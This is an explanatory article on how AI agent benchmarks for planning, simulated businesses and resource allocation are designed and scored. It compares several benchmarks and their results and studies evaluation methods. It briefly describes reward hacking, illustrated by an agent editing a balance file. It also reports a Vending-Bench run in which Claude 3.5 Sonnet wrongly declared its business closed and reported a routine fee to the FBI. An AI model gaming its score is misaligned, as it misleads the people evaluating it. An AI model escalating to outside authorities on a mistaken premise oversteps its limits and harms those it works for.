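# Benchmarks for long-horizon planning, resource allocation, machine-learning research and few-shot forecasting, and how they are designed

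## What these benchmarks test and how one is put together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks for language models work like multiple-choice exams. A newer group of benchmarks tests four abilities that such exams measure poorly: carrying out a plan over many steps, allocating scarce resources, doing machine-learning research, and forecasting from only a few examples.

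The four kinds of benchmark pose similar problems, though they seem unrelated. The system faces either a long series of steps that depend on one another or an outcome that nobody can know yet. Money, time or computing power runs out along the way. Feedback comes late, often long after the decision it concerns.

The following invented task has all of these features. An AI system orders ingredients for a school canteen for ten weeks, starting with £2,000 and sales figures for the previous six weeks. Orders placed on a Monday arrive the following Monday, and the canteen throws away any fresh food it has not sold by Friday. If the system orders too much in week two, the harm becomes visible only in week four, when the canteen can't pay for the end-of-term lunch because it spent the money on fresh food that it threw away.

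Splitting this job into quiz questions would leave out most of the work, which is identifying the number that matters and when to decide. For example, a question might ask how many portions the canteen should order if it sold 300 meals last week and expects to sell 10% more. A model can answer 330 with arithmetic alone, because the question supplies both the number and the moment. Quiz questions are also independent, so a wrong answer loses only one mark, whereas a wrong order in the canteen changes every week after it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, lists performance drift and the cumulative effect of decisions among the things that short tests cannot capture. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about a simulated vending-machine business, Petersson (2026) gives much the same reason for having built one: most benchmarks in 2024 were single-step questions, and business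 decisions have to fit together over time.

There is evidence that the difference matters in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) covers more than 3,100 recorded attempts by GPT-5 variants and Claude models in four domains. The models performed strongly on short and medium-length tasks but often broke down on long, interdependent ones. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), whose 46 tasks can take hundreds of steps, agents often failed even though many of their individual steps were sound, because they did not keep making progress, check that they had finished, or finish within budget. The last two studies were designed to find long tasks that break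 agents, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size in everyday work.

### The agent and what surrounds it

To do the canteen job, a language model has to become an agent, which means it acts in repeated steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools might be a function that places an order, another that returns the day's sales, and a third that moves the clock to the next morning. The program that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and a loop is called the scaffold, or harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that a score for "an agent" is a score for the model and the scaffold together.

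The scaffold matters more as tasks get longer, because every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. Ten weeks of sales reports and supplier emails may overflow the window. The scaffold then has to summarise or drop older material, and may lose the price the agent agreed with the dairy in week one. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists hard limits on context length among the recurring failures of a GPT-5 agent at research tasks, along with impatience and poor time management. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, attributes success or failure to the whole pipeline of planning, memory and execution rather than to any one part.

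A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Two runs by the same agent will differ, because a model's output is partly random and the simulated pupils may also choose their lunches by chance. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Using the same seed for every model makes the test equal by bringing in the same pupils on the same days, but the model's output can still vary between runs. Government evaluators note in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs vary even when the tester has turned off deliberate randomness, for instance because of how a provider batches its requests.

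A long-horizon task needs many steps that depend on one another, and its result is known only late. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the field's usual measure of length, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%.

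### The choices every designer makes

A designer could invent the canteen's customers, copy a real school's records, or adapt a published textbook problem. Writing long tasks by hand is slow and expensive, so *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) partly automated the work by reconstructing tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 conference papers, used a language model and some filters to narrow them to 90, and picked five by hand. Public material carries a risk of contamination, which means that the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. If the canteen problem is in a textbook with its solution, a model may score well by recalling that solution.

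The designer also has to decide what the agent can see besides the six weeks of sales. If the demand figures come from a real school that has put its catering accounts online, an agent with a search tool could look up the very weeks it has to plan for. This is leakage, which means that the answer reaches the model during the test through search results, the prompt or the choice of question. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) guards against it by isolating the working agent from the hidden test data and having a separate agent compute the score. Withholding too much information also spoils a test. If the designer takes points off when the canteen runs out of vegetarian meals, the instructions have to mention vegetarian meals. Anthropic advises designers to write a reference solution that passes every check, because a task that strong models fail across many attempts is usually broken.

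The £2,000 is part of the task's story, and the designer separately limits what the agent itself can use to, say, four hours, 500 tool calls and $10 in model fees. In Garikaparthi and colleagues' table of some 25 research benchmarks, time limits run from 30 minutes to 32 hours and costs from about $1 to about $466. More computation per answer generally produces a better answer, so scores obtained under different limits are hard to compare.

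Designers disagree most about how to turn the result into a number. A verifier, a program that decides whether an answer or plan is correct, could replay the ten weeks and check that the canteen's cash never fell below zero. This check is quick, cheap to run and consistent, but it would also pass an agent that never ordered any food. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in a customer-service benchmark, where some requests were deliberately impossible and the correct response was to change nothing. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. They say that in any agent test, an agent should be able to succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should give a pass if and only if the agent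 has succeeded.

Pass or fail is also a coarse measure for a ten-week job. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* tested 15 models on 77 tasks and found many cases in which pass/fail scoring counted hours of useful progress as total failure. The benchmark gives credit for parts of the work. Output that no program can check, such as a letter explaining the menu to parents, can be graded by a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *LH-Bench* (2026) argues that experts should write those criteria. Model judges need to be checked against people. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, the judge's explanations of why agents failed matched human ones with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human annotators matched each other at only 0.61, so the judge was compared with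 labels that people often disagreed about.

Designers must then combine the results of several runs into one figure. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Both figures describe the agent accurately, but a school would care about the first.

A number also needs something to stand next to. Suppose that a naive rule (order whatever sold last week) ends the ten weeks with £2,600, that an expert's reference solution ends with £3,800, and that the agent ends with £3,200. A normalised score puts the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1:

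normalised score = (agent − start) / (reference − start) = (3,200 − 2,600) / (3,800 − 2,600) = 0.5

Garikaparthi and colleagues instead divide the agent's score by the reference score alone, which would give this agent 0.84. Their formula would give 0.53 to an agent that left the £2,000 in the bank and fed nobody, whereas the formula above gives −0.5. A human baseline, the score of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, would also allow a comparison with people, but it means paying canteen managers to spend hours in a simulator. *Automating ML for Science* includes published baselines and several runs per task but no results from human researchers, which the paper lists as its main gap.

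Last, the designer decides what to publish. Open tasks, code and logs let others find mistakes, but the answers may then end up in the next model's training data. Reporting has also been weak. Zhu and colleagues examined ten well-known agent benchmarks, and none met all their reporting criteria. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US standards institute NIST opened to public comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network's guide of July 2026 does not cover how to build new tests.

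### Five canteens

Given the same school, five groups of designers would build five different tests.

Planning researchers, who study how programs find a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal, would write down every rule, have the agent submit all ten orders in advance, and use a verifier to check the orders against the rules. Andon Labs, the company that Petersson co-founded, would have the agent work week by week, haggling with suppliers and selling to customers who react to prices, and would use the bank balance as the score. METR would more likely give the agent a few years of sales data and a graphics processor, ask for a model that predicts hidden weeks with less error, and give experts the same problem with a time limit.

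Replication benchmarks start from published research. The agent would get a paper on canteen demand and have to reproduce its findings, and human or machine graders would grade the work against a detailed rubric. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting with expert panels and tournaments, and Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, would use a real canteen instead of the simulator. They would ask in September how likely it is to sell more than 3,000 meals in November, then wait for the result. Tests of series forecasting are similar to this last approach. The model gets the six weekly sales figures and has to continue them.

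These groups differ on five questions. The first is whether anybody can keep the answers from the models, or whether the only safe answer is one that does not exist yet, which means waiting for it. The second is saturation, when a benchmark no longer separates the best models because their scores crowd near its ceiling. A bank balance has no obvious ceiling, and a program can always generate a bigger planning puzzle, but a bigger puzzle is not necessarily more informative. The third is length, since ten linked weeks may test something that ten separate weeks do not, or may just give the same weaknesses more chances to show. The fourth is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that the task's author did not intend and would not accept, as when the agent finds the file with the canteen's bank balance and edits it. The fifth is whether an agent that earns its £3,200 fairly could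 do the job of a canteen manager, which is still unclear because a manager also has to deal with a broken freezer and a cook who is off sick.

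## The case for plans that a program can check

Of the five canteen tests, the planning researchers' version has the results least open to dispute. A plan either reaches the goal without breaking a rule or it doesn't, so a verifier that needs little compute can replace expert graders and model judges. When a plan fails, the verifier can identify the step where it failed. Because the rules are explicit, a second program can also generate as many new problems as needed.

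Formal problems also allow controlled experiments. A designer can change a problem's wording without changing its solution, so any change in the score beyond chance must come from the wording. This is much harder to do with a simulated business or a research paper.

### How PlanBench works

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, applied this approach to language models. Each problem has a domain, a starting state and a goal. A state is a set of facts, such as "the red block is clear". The domain lists the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. In symbols, an action *a* is allowed in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the new state

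s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is valid if every action is allowed when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal.

The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. A block is clear when nothing lies on it and the hand isn't holding it. Suppose that yellow sits on red, that blue stands alone on the table, and that the goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow. The shortest plan has six steps:

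| Step | Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from red | Yellow is on red and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds yellow; red is clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear; hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up blue | Blue is on the table and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds blue |
| 4 | Stack blue on yellow | Hand holds blue; yellow is clear | Blue is on yellow and clear; yellow is not clear; hand is empty |
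| 5 | Pick up red | Red is on the table and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds red |
| 6 | Stack red on blue | Hand holds red; blue is clear | Red is on blue; the tower is complete |

An agent might instead put red on blue as soon as it has moved yellow out of the way. That achieves half the goal in four steps, but red is now on top of blue, so the agent can't pick blue up and move it onto yellow. A validator that replays this plan stops at step five and reports that blue is not clear.

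PlanBench automates both writing the problems and checking the plans. A generator produces random starting states and goals. Fast Downward, an existing planning program, supplies reference plans, and a translator uses fixed templates to turn the formal problem into English. The prompt gives the model the rules, one solved example and a new problem, and the model answers with one action per line. The translator converts those lines back into formal notation, and a validator called VAL replays them. VAL accepts any valid plan, even if it differs from the reference plan. In one printed example, GPT-4's plan passed with six actions although four would have been enough. The same plan would have failed in a separate set of tasks that require an optimal plan. In other tasks, the model must find the flaw in a plan or replan after an unexpected change. Valmeekam and colleagues produced about 26,250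 prompts this way, including 600 main Blocksworld problems.

### Renaming the blocks

Mystery Blocksworld is the controlled experiment. It keeps the same rules but uses misleading names, so the two versions are the same problem for a classical planner. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". A block that was on another now "craves" it. The first step of the plan above becomes "feast object a from object b", and the prompt lists the facts that must hold before that action is allowed.

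In 2023 GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 ordinary problems (34.3%), 26 when the names were misleading (4.3%), and 12 when the names were random strings (2%). Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 probably solved the ordinary problems by pattern matching, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

The drop shows that GPT-4 depended on familiar words. It is less clear that GPT-4 wasn't planning, because a person who learnt the game as feasting and craving would presumably make more mistakes too. Later work suggests a more gradual effect. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed Blocksworld a few terms at a time, and valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model never refused to try, and the extra failures were malformed actions or actions whose preconditions didn't hold. *Fluid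 Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It found that one of them, QwQ-32B, did very well on both versions but typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a renamed problem, far more than for an ordinary one. So a model may be able to overcome unfamiliar names with more computation, at least in part.

### Where the models stand

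The early results no longer describe the best models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, updated 2026) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the International Planning Competition. They gave the language models no tools and ran three strong classical planners on the same problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They checked every plan with VAL. The table gives the number solved out of 360.

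| System | Ordinary names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

These problems are also much bigger than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new set goes up to 477 blocks and more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem.

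Results vary widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where the best classical planner solved 38, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The comparison also counts any valid plan as a success. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every block down to the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch, a safe method that often uses more moves than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise starts from parity with LAMA and examines how good the plans are. The classical planners also run on a single processor core, often for seconds, while the language models use orders of magnitude more energy. Few people would use a language model to stack blocks, so the score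 matters mainly as evidence about a general ability.

The problems were new, so the models could not have recalled the answers, but they could have memorised the domains. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a renamed domain from its structure, such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with every word replaced. It did this consistently in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. If recognition explained its high score, renaming should have sharply lowered the score in the domains it didn't recognise. It solved only seven fewer problems there (down from 141 to 134), the same net loss as in the domains it did recognise (from 104 to 97). This is fairly good evidence against pure recall, although all eight domains had been public for years.

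The experiment also shows that a program can generate endless new problems of the same kind that one recipe may solve. Problem size is an imperfect way to control difficulty too. Debnath and colleagues tested an old planning heuristic that estimates plan length by ignoring everything that actions delete. Its ranking of problems had a mean correlation of 0.93 with their ranking by shortest plan, so a designer can sort new problems by formal difficulty without solving them. But formal difficulty isn't the same as difficulty for a language model. The renaming changed the model's success without changing the formal difficulty, and GPT-4 in 2023 was not reliably better at PlanBench problems with shorter solutions.

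### Budgets that bind the whole plan

A Blocksworld prompt contains everything the planner needs to know, whereas most of the work in planning a holiday is finding out what is available and fitting it together. In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the task more like planning a holiday while keeping the automatic check. They built a closed database of almost four million records, including flights, hotels and restaurants, which agents search using six tools. A program picked cities, dates and requirements at random, and GPT-4 wrote them up as 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Twenty graduate students then wrote a plan for each request to make sure it could be met. The designers reset each budget to match the cost of the human plan, since their first budgets might have been too generous.

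A script checks each travel plan against eight commonsense rules, such as having somewhere to sleep every night, and up to five kinds of explicit requirement, such as the budget or a ban on flying. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 0.6% of tasks when it had to find the information itself and 4.4% when the designers gave it the information. Agents repeated searches with the wrong dates, got stuck in loops, or used the same flight number for the outward and return journeys. These results are for models from early 2024 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

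The scoring rule has a large effect on these results. With tools, GPT-4-Turbo passed 63.3% of the individual common-sense checks, but only 2.0% of its plans passed all eight. If each check had an independent 63.3% chance of passing, about 2.6% of plans would pass all eight (0.633⁸), which is close to the observed rate. An all-or-nothing score is right for a traveller, who can't use a trip with a missing night, but it makes moderately unreliable agents look almost completely incapable.

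*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses tighter constraints. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The designers start with a basic outline, such as a destination and a date, and add personal wishes ("a flight departing after 7:00 AM"). Then they add obstacles that the agent can discover only by searching, such as a museum that is closed on the planned day. Finally, they adjust the database so that exactly one best solution remains, and people check the finished task. In shopping tasks, a coupon may make a basket with a more expensive item cheaper overall, so picking the cheapest version of each product can give the wrong answer.

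The shopping score requires an exact match with the correct basket. For travel, code runs 21 checks on a minute-by-minute itinerary and tests whether it meets every personal wish. The strict travel score requires the itinerary to pass all of these tests. The best model, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, got 35.0% of travel tasks and 54.2% of shopping tasks completely right, an average of 44.6%. Its partial-credit score for travel was 85.8%, so most of its failed itineraries were probably nearly right. It made about 224 tool calls per travel task. The paper is inconsistent about second place in shopping. Gemini 3 Flash scores 60.0% in the text, which would put it first, but 51.7% in the results table.

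Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, some of which contained several errors. The most common error, with 153 cases, was failing to make the whole plan fit together, for instance by overlapping activities or combining coupons poorly. In another 107 cases, the agent missed an unstated limit, for instance by booking four people onto a flight with two seats left. An agent could choose every hotel and train correctly and still make either error. The models tested date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

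### When the tools stop working

DeepPlanning's databases don't change while the agent works, and its tools behave as described. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume that tools behave as described. It comes from a different group than PlanBench. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks, such as tracing the status of a refund, and 1,665 tools. The agent has to search for tools because there are too many to show at once.

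The designers define 56 types of information, such as an order number or a refund status. Each tool turns some types into others, so a program can treat the tools as links in a network and list every route from what the customer supplies to what the customer wants. The program discards tasks with no route, and the designers keep only those whose shortest route takes at least five tool calls. An agent's answer counts only if it is correct and comes from a valid tool result, so the agent gets no credit for a correct guess.

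In the harder setting, the benchmark replaces some of the tools on those routes. A replacement may return an error message, do a similar but different job, or return nonsense without an error, such as a refund status of "tuna". The benchmark always leaves at least one working route.

With no tools blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 77.06%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.90%. GPT-5.4 fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. Nonsense output with no error message lowered scores more than error messages did, presumably because the agent had no sign that it needed another route. Liu and colleagues also tried telling agents to continue whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer. Most gained less than five percentage points, even though the message implied that they were wrong.

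The list of valid routes makes it possible to find where a run went wrong. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures without blocking, the agent made some progress, took an unhelpful step, and never made progress again. Agents seldom took unhelpful steps for lack of options. Across the four models in this analysis, the agent had already found a useful tool before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs. It tended to use the tools it had found most recently. The analysis did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent, which may fail differently.

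### What the checker can't see

The newer benchmarks address one objection to formal planning fairly well, because agents now have to look for information, notice when it is wrong and change course, and a program can still check the result. But the checks are somewhat less reliable than VAL's, which don't depend on a language model. TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning both use a language model to turn the written itinerary into a form that the code can read, so a good plan could fail because the model converted it wrongly. In PlanBench-XL, language models proposed the tools and wrote the reference answers, and people inspected only part of the material.

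The harder objection is that a checker enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down, so the canteen check passed an agent that ordered no food. TravelPlanner can also reject a plan that a traveller might want, because it fails any plan that visits the same restaurant twice. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about common sense and that their rules reflect their own consensus. A sample itinerary in DeepPlanning puts three people on a train at 06:19 and has them at their hotel by 07:56, which might be feasible, but they might not enjoy it.

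Two benchmarks test how well agents handle such unwritten goals. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) includes conversations in which the agent has to draw out preferences the user hasn't stated, and requests it should recognise as impossible. *Trip+* (2026) gives the agent 153 conversations with travellers who have different profiles and may change their minds. Code checks the stated requirements, then a language model simulates the traveller's experience minute by minute and scores factors such as tiredness, bad weather and worry about money. Agents often produced feasible trips that suited the traveller badly. That finding is plausible, but it rests partly on a model's estimate of how tired a simulated traveller would be, and formal planning was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

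## The case for simulated businesses scored in money

In a simulated business, the score comes from the accounts. An owner who sets bad prices or forgets to reorder stock has less money at the end of the year, so the designer doesn't need a list of rules for a good plan or a judge to estimate how much a simulated customer enjoyed the result.

In the 2025 paper that introduced Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs chose a vending machine because each part of running one, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple. When an agent fails at a long task that is also difficult, such as research, it is hard to tell whether it lost track of what it was doing or couldn't do one of the steps. When every step is easy, a failure probably means that the agent lost track. They measured profit partly for safety reasons, because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a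 system that can acquire money, and they wanted to know how well models do it.

Profit also reflects how much each mistake costs, unlike TravelPlanner's all-or-nothing score. A vending machine that runs out of crisps for an afternoon loses a few dollars, while one that stands empty for a month loses a month's income. A slightly better agent should therefore earn slightly more, and the score has no fixed maximum.

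### A year with one vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, the agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Under the instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock adds nothing to the score.

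The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them, agrees on prices and places orders. When the goods reach its storage room, it moves them into the machine. Card payments reach its account automatically, but it has to collect the cash. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. This is far more than fits in the agent's context window, so Andon Labs provides tools for notes and reminders.

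Much of the difficulty comes from the people the agent deals with. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or offer one deal and then substitute a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Unhappy customers may demand refunds. Deliveries may be late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business, so an agent with only one supplier can run out of stock even after months of good decisions.

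Equations simulate the buyers. In the first version, GPT-4o generated a reference price for each product, the usual daily sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Every day the program adjusted sales for the difference between the agent's price and the reference price, and for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products. It then added random noise.

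Suppose that a drink costs the agent $1, has a reference price of $2, sells 10 cans a day at that price, and has an elasticity of −1.5. In its simplest form, the rule is

cans sold = 10 × (1 − 1.5 × (price − 2) / 2)

At $2 the agent makes $10 a day. At $2.50 it sells 6.25 cans on average and makes about $9.38. The best price is about $2.17, which makes $10.21. The agent can't see these numbers and has to infer them from sales, which also change with the weather. In the best run of the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern that a human player in the same simulator did not notice.

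### From the first version to the second

The first version stopped each run after 2,000 messages, so agents got through different numbers of days. Its score was net worth, which included unsold stock at the wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218, but only one of its five runs ended with more cash than its starting $500. In the run with the highest net worth, it kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Under the second version's rules, Claude would get no credit for that stock, and every agent that stays solvent runs for a full year.

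Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Such failures usually had a trivial cause. An email gave the expected delivery date, and Sonnet tried to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived, and got an error message. A person would have checked again later, but Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

Backlund and Petersson tested the simplest explanation for the agents' breakdowns, that their memory had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. This is decent evidence against that explanation, but nine averages of five runs each are too few to rule out much else.

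The human comparison relied on only one person, who played for five hours and finished with $844, more than every model's average except those of Sonnet and o3-mini. That session covered 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept making sales until day 102 on average. The claim that people would be more consistent rested partly on the player's opinion that bankruptcy was very unlikely.

The models in that paper are old, and the benchmark's second version probably measures something slightly different in current ones. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding or negotiating low prices. If the best models all stay coherent, the differences between their scores may now depend more on bargaining.

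### What the models earn

The table combines the top of Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard with the company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which added three models.

| Model | Average final balance | ± on the leaderboard | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 5 |
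| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | 6 |

Scores vary widely, and an earlier model, Grok 4.3, finished with an average of $35. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the successive record scores. The line rises by $822 a month and fits closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Records can only go up, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks, but it does suggest that the top score has risen fairly steadily.

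Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the simulated year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of that. Because the $63,000 figure is an estimate, it is weaker evidence than a balance someone has reached in the simulator.

Five runs aren't many for a test this variable. The ± could be the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary around the average, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average itself. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by $4,333. That lead is very secure if the ± is the standard deviation (about 4.1 standard errors), but only likely if it is the standard error (about 1.8). Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are only $245 apart, too close to rank in either case. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Claude Opus 5,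 which could also be chance.

The uncertainty falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it for GPT-6 Astra would take 20 runs. Andon Labs puts the cost of one run at $810 in model fees, so 20 would cost about $16,200. GPT-6 Sol gets 93% of Astra's score at $104 a run, and the lower cost matters to anyone who would have to pay for the agent out of the profits.

An average also hides how reliable an agent is. Two runs that end with $500 and $19,500 have the same arithmetic mean as two that end with $10,000 each. The leaderboard also offers the geometric mean, which multiplies the n balances and takes the nth root. This would give the uneven agent about $3,100 and the steady one $10,000. An owner with a single machine would probably prefer to rank agents by geometric mean.

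### Competitors at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes a series of games in which the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems but not which ones, because they all used human names. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol priced a drink at $2.14 while its competitors charged $2.15, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

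A good price in the solo test depends on hidden numbers that an agent can gradually learn. In the Arena, it also depends on what the agent's neighbours charge, and they react to its prices. An agent that understands its customers may still start a price war that leaves everyone poorer. Andon Labs ran four games between three new models. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three earned less than they had in the solo test, with a drop of 27% for GPT-6 Sol and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5.

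Competition makes the test harder to saturate, because the opponents improve too, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret. A balance of $8,000 against weak opponents may be a worse result than $6,000 against strong ones, so results from different line-ups aren't comparable. Four games are also too few to separate second place from third when the gap is $164.

### A startup with staff and clients

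*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) puts the agent in charge of a simulated startup for a year, which takes hundreds of turns. The agent starts with $200,000, manages employees and chooses which contracts to accept, without seeing all the relevant information. Some clients are adversarial and the payroll keeps growing, so a bad contract uses up staff time while the company still has to pay wages.

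The allocation problem is more complex than a vending machine's because people's time is scarce as well as money. One failure He and colleagues name is over-parallelisation, or taking on too much at once. Suppose two contracts, due in weeks 10 and 20, would each occupy the whole team for ten weeks. A team that does the earlier one first meets both deadlines. If it splits its time equally between them, it finishes both in week 20 and misses the first deadline.

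He et al. tested 12 models with three random seeds each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average final funds, at $1.27 million. GLM-5 reached $1.21 million and cost one-eleventh as much to run. Only three of the 12 models consistently finished with more than the starting $200,000.

That last result shows more about the spread between seeds than the two averages do. Nine models did not reliably end the year with more money than they started with, and a business that survives under only some seeds is a poor investment. The gap between the top two models is fragile, because each had only three runs and a single Claude Opus 4.6 run that ended $180,000 lower would have erased it. YC-Bench is open-source and configurable, so other researchers can add seeds or change the payroll to see whether the ranking holds.

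### When the best allocation is known

In both simulators, the most an agent could earn in a year is unknown. *EconEvals* (2025) tests agents on procurement (choosing what to buy), scheduling and pricing. In each task, the agent takes one action per period for 100 periods and receives feedback after each action. Every period, by contrast with the simulators, has a well-defined best action, so the scorer can measure how far any other action falls short of it.

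In a made-up example, an agent has a budget of 100 and can buy at most one of each of three items. A costs 60 and is worth 90, B costs 50 and is worth 70, and C costs 50 and is worth 65.

| Purchase | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 65 |
| A and B | 110 | over budget |
| A and C | 110 | over budget |
| B and C | 100 | 135 |
| A, B and C | 160 | over budget |

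A plausible rule is to buy whatever gives the most value per unit of cost. A gives 1.5, B gives 1.4 and C gives 1.3, so the agent buys A. It then has 40 left and can't afford anything else. Its purchase is worth 90 and the best possible purchase is worth 135, so it scores 90/135, or about 0.67.

Without the figure of 135, 90 would look like a good result, since it beats both of the other single items. The designer could not tell that a third of the possible value was missing, or that the cause was the 40 left unspent. Similarly, nobody has computed the maximum vending-machine score, so a rise from $11,000 to $15,000 could be most of the remaining improvement or a small part of it.

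A known optimum also helps to separate bad decisions from bad luck. If an agent stocks up on cold drinks before an unusually rainy week, its balance falls even if the order was the best one given the forecast. When the best action for each period is known, a scorer can give the order full credit. Someone who sees only the year-end balance can't tell this agent from one that ordered carelessly.

Comparing a score with the optimum is still not enough. The example has four affordable purchases with an average value of (90 + 70 + 65 + 135) / 4 = 90, so an agent that picked one at random would also average 90 / 135 = 0.67. A normalised score that sets random choice to 0 would give the value-per-cost rule 0, which describes its performance here much better.

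This precision requires the designer to reduce the whole problem to numbers. A program can find the best basket because costs and values are fixed, but it can't easily find the best email to send a stubborn wholesaler. Scoring each period against its own best action also works less well when a decision's benefits come much later. For example, spending $300 on stock lowers today's balance but may be the agent's best decision of the month.

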